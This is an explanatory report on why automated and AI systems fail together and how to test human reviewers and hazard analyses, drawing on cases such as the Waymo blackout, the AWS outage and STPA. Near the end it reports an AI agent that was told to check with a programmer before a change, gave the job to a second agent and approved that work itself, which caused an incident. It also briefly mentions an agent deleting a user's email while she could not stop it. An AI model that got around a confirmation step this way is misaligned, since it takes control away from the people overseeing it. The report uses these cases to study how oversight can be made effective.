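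*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), measured how similar different language models' mistakes are. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying from another supplier may therefore do less to avoid shared errors as models improve.

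Kim and colleagues had language models rank real CVs for simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had independently ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. But shared errors don't explain all of these rejections, because firms with the same job description should agree about people who can't do the job.

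Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a real surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Copies of a single model add very little to one another. If N forecasters have errors of the same size and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

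N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would be worth only about 1.5. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 per cent.

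Researchers disagree about what these correlations mean. In an exam where half the questions are trivial and half are impossible, any two students will get the same questions right without having anything else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed leaderboard data, allowing for each question's difficulty. The extra agreement between models mostly shrank, and in some cases became slightly negative. But they had to infer the difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation disappeared, because the method treated any question that all those models failed as simply hard. They conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right.

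An applicant whom every firm rejects faces the same outcome whether the models share a flaw or her CV is hard to assess. The cause matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to pay for a second model, however, because a different model will not help much with cases that are hard for all models.

A shared model may benefit applicants on average. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that firms will hire about as many people in total, and that applicants with several offers can choose the job they prefer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that, in the same analysis, outcomes become more variable for people at high risk. It also summarises an earlier proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm separately and still leave everyone worse off overall than less accurate but independent judgements would.

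### Waymo's taxis in a power cut

A fleet of identical vehicles can fail together even when each one follows its rules. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. At a junction with dark lights, Waymo's driverless taxis follow the rule that everyone stops and takes turns. In some cases the software also sends a request for a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

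Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" of confirmation requests had created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They coped for the first few hours, but from about 5 p.m. requests far exceeded the usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights.

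*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling 40 per cent more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and thinks its staff were too busy to record every incident.

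The backlog depends on how fast requests arrive and how fast operators can answer them. If operators can answer 20 requests a minute and 10 normally arrive, there is hardly any wait, and half the staff's time is spare. If a power cut raises arrivals to 25 a minute, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The stationary cars also slow the traffic around them.

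A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 remote operators. The power cut made the requests arrive together, so the assumption behind the staffing failed when the city most needed clear roads. The earlier rule for when a component should abstain has the same weakness. One taxi waiting for an operator delays other people by two minutes, but hundreds waiting at once can block a city, so the harm from abstaining depends on how many other taxis are abstaining at the same time.

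Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), argued that the cars could have kept traffic moving without the confirmation step. But Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Whether to drop the confirmation step during a blackout depends on how often an operator's check prevents a mistake. If it prevents one dangerous crossing in a million, dropping it is easy to justify, but if it prevents one in a thousand, 7,000 crossings without it could include seven dangerous ones.

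A software update can spread an inadequate repair to every car in a fleet. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because they had driven into construction zones. More of the cars did so in November, after the company had made corrections, and the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways.

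### How one fault spread through Amazon's cloud

Components can also fail together because they depend on the same service. Many companies run their websites and software on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains an outage that began in its Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours.

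The first fault was in the program that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Three copies of the program ran independently so that if one broke, the others could carry on. One copy was unusually slow and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. Nothing could find the database any more, and engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m.

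The database was working again, but the outage continued for nearly 12 hours. The system that manages EC2, AWS's rental computer service, needs the database to renew a short-lived record, or lease, for each physical machine. Many leases had expired, and when the system tried to renew them all, requests timed out before it could complete them and went back in the queue. For example, if a system completes 500 requests a minute and each expires after ten minutes, it will spend all its time on expired requests once the queue exceeds 5,000. Engineers got the EC2 system working again by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran it.

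New computers then started before their network connections were ready. A separate monitor checked them, got no response, and took them out of service. It put them back when a later check succeeded, and the extra switching overloaded the monitor as well. Some healthy capacity went out of service until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

The monitor was locally coherent, because removing a computer that doesn't respond is usually right. Here the computers were healthy and only their connections were late, so this part of the outage was context blindness that followed from a malfunction elsewhere. Woods calls this a "wide swath" outage, in which one breakdown takes critical services away from many users who seem unconnected to it. To estimate its exposure, an organisation has to list the services its suppliers depend on as well as its own. For example, some customers of Redshift,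 an AWS data service, lost access in every region of the world for about an hour and a half because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia.

### Ways to limit the harm and what they cost

A rate limit caps the number of actions per minute, whether the actions are right or wrong. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in and blocked any excess. Choosing a limit that leaves room for a busy day is difficult. Limits also slow a system's recovery when it is catching up. After AWS restricted requests for new computers, customers kept getting refusals for hours, and AWS did not remove the last restriction until 1:50 p.m. It now plans to base some of its limits on queue length, which should slow work only when there is a backlog.

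A circuit breaker, such as the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, stops a component completely when a measurement crosses a threshold. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. This gave people and programs time to detect that prices had fallen too far. Within weeks, the stock exchanges proposed five-minute pauses for individual shares, according to the SEC.

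Stopping is safe for a trading program because an order can usually wait. It is less safe for a car in the middle of a junction, so the designer must decide what state the component should stop in. A breaker can also do harm if it trips for the wrong reason. The AWS monitor that removed unresponsive computers was a kind of breaker, and AWS is now adding a limit to how much capacity the monitor can remove.

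A staged release gives a new version only a small share of the work at first. If the version would make a million decisions a day at full scale and gets one in 1,000 wrong, a day's trial on 1 per cent of the work causes about 10 errors instead of 1,000. Staging also means that users wait longer for improvements and staff have to maintain two versions at once. The early stages can reveal a problem only if they include the situation that causes it. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the customer orders that would use it began only on 1 August, so the staging tested almost nothing. A trial on an ordinary Saturday would not have revealed the backlog at Waymo either.

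Rolling back to the previous version can stop an error sooner if that version is safe. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse. A team should therefore rehearse a rollback on a copy of the system before it needs one. It must also keep the old version compatible with new data, although this work usually turns out to be unnecessary. Rollback cannot undo actions the system has already completed, such as sending a letter or making a trade.

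Using different models reduces the chance that everyone makes the same mistake, but by less than people may expect. If two models each make an error in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong in

0.1² + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.073,

or 7.3 per cent of cases. Diversity can also mean accepting a less accurate model. If the five firms in the hiring example switched to five independent models that each wrongly reject 12 per cent of suitable applicants, only about one person in 40,000 would be shut out everywhere, but the total number of wrong rejections would rise by a fifth. Each firm would bear the cost of its worse model, while most of the benefit would go to applicants whom it may never meet. Firms are therefore unlikely to diversify enough unless a regulator or a large customer asks them to.

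Spare human capacity is expensive because most of it is idle on most days. In the queue example, the company would need a quarter more operators to keep up with 25 requests a minute, and half its existing staff time is already spare. It could instead train other employees to help in an emergency, or let operators answer a hundred identical requests with one decision. The second option is much cheaper, but one wrong decision would then apply to all hundred requests. San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. The city had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

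## Testing whether people can notice and stop a failure

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to spot a bad decision and stop it. A malfunction often makes this easier by producing an error message or an absurd result, but a locally coherent error usually produces neither.

Suppose a hospital program drafts prescriptions and a pharmacist approves them. A clerk has typed a child's weight as 32 kilograms instead of 23. The program calculates the correct dose for a 32-kilogram child, which is about 40 per cent too much for this one. The draft looks like the 300 others the pharmacist sees that day. If she checks the dose against the recorded weight, the two agree. To catch the mistake, she would have to check something other than the record, for example by looking at the child.

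When several components interact, one can also hide another's mistake. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter showed the aircraft almost on the ground. The autothrottle cut engine power, as it should just before touchdown. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on the approach path, which therefore looked normal while the speed fell. The crew had joined the path from above and needed to slow down, so low power seemed normal too. They noticed the problem only when the aircraft was about to stall, and it crashed short of the runway, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board, as quoted by Code7700, a website for pilots, blamed a "convergence of circumstances".

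Software agents may make such sequences harder to reconstruct. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a hypothetical disaster that unfolds in two minutes but takes three days to reconstruct, because every agent's decision was correct and no log contains an error.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people struggle to supervise machines. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the job as they can, which leaves operators with the hard parts that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

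Taking over when the machine can't handle a situation is hard because something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warned that an expert who spends years monitoring may become a novice again. Operators who ran a plant by hand might also come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, which isn't possible for someone who has to take over in seconds.

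Pilots can lose confidence as well as skill. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who feel fully in control only when all the automation is on and so are reluctant to switch any of it off, even in an emergency.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happened. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a computer makes decisions better and faster than the operator, the operator can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

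Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. In a later review, also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch considers these problems still unresolved.

The argument applies only partly to the pharmacist, who handles every prescription rather than watching a screen for a rare event. But if nearly all the drafts are right, she will get used to approving them, and after a few years she may be slower at working out a dose herself.

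### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

By the 1990s, airline cockpits had several automated systems working at once, and their behavior sometimes surprised pilots. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) asked whether the cause was too much automation, human error or a breakdown in coordination between people and machines. They later described the troublesome kind of automation as strong, silent and difficult to direct, which also fits the software in the 737 MAX accidents.

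Strong automation has a lot of authority. Silent automation has low observability, so people can't easily tell what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. Automation that is difficult to direct has low redirectability, so people can't easily change or stop what it does.

*The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed's talk on software incidents, contrasts automation with human teams. In an emergency, an engineer can ask a colleague what they are looking at, and tell them to drop it and help with something more urgent. Automation can act without being asked, but it may offer no way to check what it is doing or redirect it.

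In the re-analysis mentioned earlier, Rayo and colleagues studied eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Woods describes their method as process tracing centred on the automation, which means reconstructing each event step by step with a focus on the automated systems. They studied how mismatches developed between the crew's actions, the machines' actions and the actual situation, and how those mismatches ended. Researchers can then ask whether each automated system helped or hindered at each point.

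Automated systems sometimes counteracted crews and masked each other's faults. Some also compensated for another system's misbehaviour until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Automatic protections against failure could miss a problem, which delayed the crew's diagnosis, or give a false alert, which could prompt the wrong action. Crews sometimes couldn't tell which system had authority over what because a system's configuration had changed without a clear signal, and control then returned to them late and abruptly.

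Crews resolved many of these problems by reconfiguring the automation, which is more selective than switching everything off. On the Turkish flight, for example, the pilots could have disconnected the autothrottle and set the power by hand while the autopilot kept steering. To do that, they would have had to know which system was at fault.

Researchers selected the eighteen cases because something abnormal happened, so the cases can show how automation hinders a crew but not how often. They leave out the flights on which the same systems prevented trouble and nobody wrote a report. They are still good evidence that a crew needs controls for individual systems as well as one switch for all of them.

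### Trials with AI that is sometimes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The bias can lead the pharmacist to approve the overdose because the program suggested it (an error of commission), or to overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the program did not flag it (an error of omission).

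How often people show automation bias varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and counted each time someone followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid as automation bias. The rate was 9.0 per cent in one group (143 cases) and 3.9 per cent in the other (20 cases). The experiment did not measure errors of omission, so these figures cover only part of the problem.

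The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A hospital could easily create the same problem by letting the pharmacist approve a draft with one click but making her fill in a form to reject it.

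*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging, but experts in a study usually know they are being tested, and they may have more time than they would on a busy ward.

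The form of the help also makes a difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence questions and showed some of them the AI's two most likely answers. Their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of people without help on questions the AI had got right, and 5.3 points higher on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance (p = 0.213). The paper interprets the difference as over-reliance. This is plausible but not certain, since people did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. The pattern did not appear when people worked on separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

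In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing with AI generally did better than people or AI alone. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and reviewers must check that the claim meets a series of legal requirements. The AI gave a recommendation on each requirement. Reviewers caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that people without AI would have judged correctly. Overall, the benefit of the AI's correct advice outweighed the harm from its errors.

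The most likely reason for the better result is that the reviewers judged one requirement at a time, so they could check a recommendation without redoing the whole case. This is consistent with *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reports that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

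A short calculation shows when a reviewer improves on the component. Let a be the share of cases that the component gets right, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Together they are right in

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

of cases, which is better than the component alone if

(1 − a)d > af.

Suppose the component is right 90 per cent of the time and the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of its errors. The reviewer improves accuracy as long as she wrongly changes fewer than 6.7 per cent of the correct outputs. If the component improves to 99 per cent, that limit falls to 0.6 per cent. A reviewer who improved the results of last year's model can therefore worsen the results of this year's, unless the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she introduces.

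### Whether human review protects people or moves the blame

Many laws and company policies treat human review as a safeguard. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can override their output and stop them. Reviewers can use knowledge that the AI component lacks and notice cases its designers did not anticipate.

Critics reply that a reviewer often can't notice and stop a failure, and is mainly there to take responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the blame falls on the nearest human as the force of a crash falls on the front of a car. Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that these policies legitimise faulty tools without fixing them.

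Good evidence shows that people do correct failures in automated systems. It includes the eighteen aviation cases and a talk at a 2024 USENIX conference, which covered 189 software incidents involving automation. People had to step in to resolve 75 per cent of those incidents. The share is probably lower for automation in general, because problems that software fixes by itself may never be reported. In Baltimore County, reviewers cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes, and the harm came from what happened afterwards.

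The critics can point to the collision in Tempe. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. There was some basis for blaming her, because she was looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and Bainbridge said people can't sustain that kind of monitoring. Michigan's investigators also protected people poorly, since the agency later reversed many of the fraud findings they had handled.

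These results are consistent if review works only under certain conditions. The default-judgment reviewers could check their task in parts, and the Baltimore staff could look at the picture that had caused the alert. The Tempe operator had little to do until the moment she had to act. The critics are therefore right that a rule requiring review is not evidence that people are protected. An organisation that relies on reviewers should have to show that they catch errors, as Green also proposes.

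### Four questions about a reviewer

Before testing reviewers, it is worth checking whether they could possibly succeed. This takes a few hours of watching them work and asking questions.

Testers should first find out whether people have enough time to notice and stop a failure. They should measure how long a full check takes, including finding the file and calling a colleague, and compare it with the time between the component's output and the harm. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She argued that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

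Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the component or its inputs. The pharmacist could use the weight from the child's last visit, or ask a parent. A second AI model may not be an independent check, because models share many errors. *Trusting the Tool* examines the related risk that a language model checking code for security flaws will rely too much on assurances from another program.

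People with formal authority to stop a component may be discouraged from using it, so it helps to ask what happened to the last person who did. If the pharmacist's manager praises her for clearing the queue and questions each rejection, she will probably reject less often. A long period without rejections is a warning sign unless an audit shows there were no errors to reject.

Finally, people need a working way to stop the component. Summer Yue was authorized to stop the agent that was deleting her email, but she couldn't do it from her phone. Reed describes a programmer who told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check with him before changing a phrase. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then itself approved that agent's work, and the change caused an incident. A confirmation step is safer if the software that makes the change requires the person's own approval.

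Slides from a 2023 USENIX conference recommend showing operators what automation has done and what it is about to do, with every step in order and all its settings. Operators should then be able to suspend or cancel a planned action. This makes the automation easier to observe and redirect, but only if it leaves people enough time to read the plan. The organisation should also rehearse stopping the component, time how long it takes, and check what state the system is left in.

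### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to plant known errors in the reviewers' normal work and record how many they catch and how quickly. Airports do this with X-ray scanners, which occasionally add a weapon to the image of a real bag and afterwards show the screener a message that it was a test.

The planted errors should be consistent with the details around them. To test the pharmacist, someone would swap the digits in a child's weight and let the program calculate the dose from it. Changing the dose itself to an absurd number would show only that she can spot absurd numbers. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a missing warning about another drug. A separate control must stop every planted prescription from reaching a patient, even if she approves it.

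Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors and the pharmacists catch 35. The catch rate is 70 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 81 per cent. If the pharmacists also found 21 real errors in that period, there were probably about 30 (21 ÷ 0.7), of which they missed nine. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

The average time taken to catch an error can mislead because it leaves out the errors that nobody caught. A better measure is the share of errors that reviewers caught before harm would have occurred. If nurses collect medicines within ten minutes and the pharmacists caught only 20 of the 50 errors by then, that share is 40 per cent. The hospital should also count how many correct drafts the pharmacists reject, since they could catch every error by rejecting every draft.

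Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling staff in advance that tests take place, and revealing each planted error as soon as they have made a decision, should reduce this problem. Planted errors should also be rare, because people find more of what they expect to find, so a test with too many errors will make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

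Rare errors make the test slower. If the pharmacists handle 600 prescriptions a day and one in 200 contains a planted error, 50 errors take about 17 days. Staff who know about the test may also pay more attention than usual. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will focus on recognising the tests, and the review will do more to assign blame than to protect patients.

If planting an error would be dangerous, the test should be run in a simulator. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 airline crews this way. Twelve crews flew a simulated Boeing 747 whose autopilot subtly stopped following the chosen heading just after they had abandoned a landing, so they had to steer by hand. Birds then damaged three of the engines. The other ten crews flew a simulated Airbus A330 with an autothrust fault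 that the researchers had invented and no manual described. The autothrust worked in some modes and switched itself off in others.

The researchers recorded the crews' actions and conversation and analysed how they kept control at several levels, from adjusting the speed to choosing a destination. The crews that did well moved often and regularly between these levels, and the analysis agreed with ratings by industry experts. Woltjer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which pilots struggled with abnormal events that came without warning and differed from their usual training. A simulator test that repeats a familiar exercise can therefore give too favourable a result.

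### Comparing reviewers with the number of cases

Even a skilled reviewer can't make up for a lack of time. Suppose the hospital's two pharmacists each have six hours a day for review, or 720 minutes between them. The program drafts 600 prescriptions a day, and 2 per cent of these, or 12, contain a serious error. A full check against independent information takes six minutes, so the pharmacists can fully check 120 drafts a day. If they look at every draft instead, they have 72 seconds for each.

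Suppose tests with planted errors show that they catch 90 per cent of errors in a full check and 25 per cent in 72 seconds. The hospital then has several options:

| What the pharmacists do | Errors among the drafts they check | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look briefly at all 600 drafts | 12 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Fully check 120 drafts chosen at random | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
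| Fully check the 120 riskiest drafts, if these contain two thirds of the errors | 8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Fully check all 600 drafts, with ten pharmacists | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 |

The hospital can say that a person reviews every prescription only if the two pharmacists look at every draft, but then they miss three quarters of the errors. The same two pharmacists would catch more than twice as many errors if they checked the riskiest drafts instead. The hospital would first have to find out which drafts are riskiest, for example by checking a random sample for a few weeks. Afterwards it would have to keep checking a small random sample in case the pattern changes.

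Catch rates may also fall during a long day. ClearanceJobs describes a Harvard Business Review study from March 2026 of workers who spend their day reviewing AI output. Those with what the researchers called "AI brain fry" made major errors 39 per cent more often than colleagues without it. This is a good reason to plant some test errors late in the afternoon, although the comparison doesn't prove that reviewing caused the workers' errors.

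The hospital might do better to give the pharmacists less to check. A simple rule could hold any prescription for a child whose recorded weight has changed by more than 15 per cent since a visit in the past three months. It would always catch the change from 23 to 32 kilograms, and the pharmacists would need to look only at the few children whose weight had really changed that much or whose record was wrong.

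## Analysing hazards before deployment and classifying incidents afterwards

Each check described so far tests for one kind of failure, so an organisation still has to decide where in its work to apply them. Engineers do this with a hazard analysis, going through the whole design to list the ways it could do harm. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from how each part might fail, while Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent.

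### Starting from the parts

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) sets out the steps of FMEA. An analyst decides the scope, divides the system into parts, and lists each part's failure modes, meaning the ways that part could fail. For each failure mode, the analyst writes down the likely causes and the worst effect, then rates how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to happen, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying these ratings gives a risk priority number, which helps the analyst decide what to fix first.

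Suppose a hospital rates failures of its storeroom barcode scanners from 1 to 5 for harm, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. A scanner breakdown does little harm (2), happens often (4) and is obvious at once (1), so it scores 8. Counting a box of ten as one item does more harm (3), happens less often (2) and is very hard to notice (5), so it scores 30. The hospital therefore deals with the miscounting first. Ranking by score needs care, because a failure that could kill someone (5) but is rare (1) and obvious (1) scores only 5.

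FMEA works well for parts that wear out or break, but it can easily miss harm that arises while every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes such a case from Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries sailed, the device disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

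An FMEA of the device would probably list a sensor that misses a theft and a sensor that falsely detects movement in a stationary car. On the ferry, the sensor correctly detected that the car was moving. An imaginative analyst could still add "disables a car that something else is carrying", but a list of broken parts gives them little reason to think of it. Pan and colleagues partly address this limitation by extending FMEA to AI systems, adding failures in the links between parts, in an agent's memory and in its behaviour.

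### Starting from the losses

STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong, a failure described in earlier sections as context blindness.

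Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions.
2. Draw the control loops, showing who or what commands each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each command and find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
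4. Work out why the controller might do any of these things.

The results become constraints on the design. For the rental car, an analyst would have to ask when the command "disable the car" could cause harm. The obvious answer is whenever the driver has a right to move the car. From there, the analyst could get fairly directly to the cases of tow trucks and ferries without supposing that a part has failed. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) choose the method for AI partly because systems that contain AI can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

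### An agent that reorders hospital supplies

Suppose a group of twelve hospitals plans to let a software agent reorder supplies. Staff scan each item they take from a storeroom, and the scans update a stock record. Every night the agent reads the record, forecasts what the wards will use, and sends orders to suppliers without anyone's approval. It can also set up a weekly order that runs until the agent cancels it.

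The hospitals want to prevent shortages from harming patients, and they want to avoid wasting money. The corresponding hazards are having less stock than patients will need before the next delivery, and having more than the wards can use before it expires.

The control loop runs from the agent to the suppliers, through their deliveries to the shelves, then to the staff, and back to the agent through the scanners. The agent's process model contains the stock record, the forecast and the usual delivery time. Simply drawing the loop shows one weakness, that the agent receives scans but never a count of what is on the shelves.

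The analysts then take the command "order this item" and look for circumstances that would make it unsafe:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent doesn't order chest drain kits although the shelf holds fewer than the wards may need before the next delivery |
| Given | The agent orders a year's supply of a drug that expires in three months |
| Mistimed | The agent orders after the supplier's Friday deadline, so nothing arrives until Tuesday |
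| Kept up too long | The agent leaves a large weekly order for masks running after an outbreak has ended |

Two of these, the missing kits and the surplus masks, are enough to show how analysts look for causes. The four failure modes from earlier sections serve as prompts:

| Possible cause | Too few chest drain kits | Too many masks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal | The agent minimises the money tied up in stock, so it runs down kits that wards seldom use | The agent counts every box that leaves the storeroom as used, although wards are piling up spares in cupboards |
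| Context blindness | Staff take kits in an emergency without scanning them, so the record shows six when the shelf is empty | The forecast assumes that the outbreak is continuing, and none of the agent's inputs would show that it has ended |
| Specification failure | Nobody specified a minimum for items that are rarely used but urgent | A rule states when to increase an order but not when to reduce it |
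| Speed and scale | All twelve hospitals run down their kits together, so none can lend any | The agent repeats the order at twelve hospitals for weeks before anyone checks the bills |

None of the eight causes in the table involves a broken part. Analysts would also list malfunctions, such as an order lost on its way to the supplier.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints by restating a hazard as a state that the system must not enter, and adds what the system must do if it enters that state anyway. For the kits, the constraint might be that every storeroom holds at least eight, whatever the forecast. Staff would count them by hand each morning and phone the supplier if there were fewer. For the masks, a repeating order might end after two weeks unless the storekeeper renews it, and the purchasing software might refuse any order that would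 raise stock above eight weeks' supply.

The constraints need the same analysis because they add new commands. If the storekeeper is on holiday during a long outbreak and nobody renews an order that ends after two weeks, the wards will be left without masks. The hospitals would need a deputy who can renew orders, and a warning a few days before one ends. Before the agent spends any money, a silent trial could then show how far the stock record drifts from the morning count.

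### What STPA costs and what it misses

The third step involves four questions about each command, so the three commands of ordering, repeating an order and cancelling one give twelve questions. A hospital with 50 automated commands would have to answer 200 questions, and many would have several answers, each of which would need to be traced to its causes. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) describes the method as rigorous but labour-intensive.

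Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured the effort in an experiment with 21 students who had experience of embedded software. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven and compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, an older method that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The students analysed the software for a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took beginners longer. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use.

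Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, report that STPA took much less time and money than the traditional methods in the comparisons they know of. It found everything those methods found, along with many more causes that involved software or no failure at all. Leveson invented the method, so a hospital using STPA for the first time should probably plan for it to go as it did for the students. *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment* (2019) compared STPA with FMEA on a radiation treatment system and also favoured STPA, for covering human and technical factors together. But a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents, since some of the extra items may never matter.

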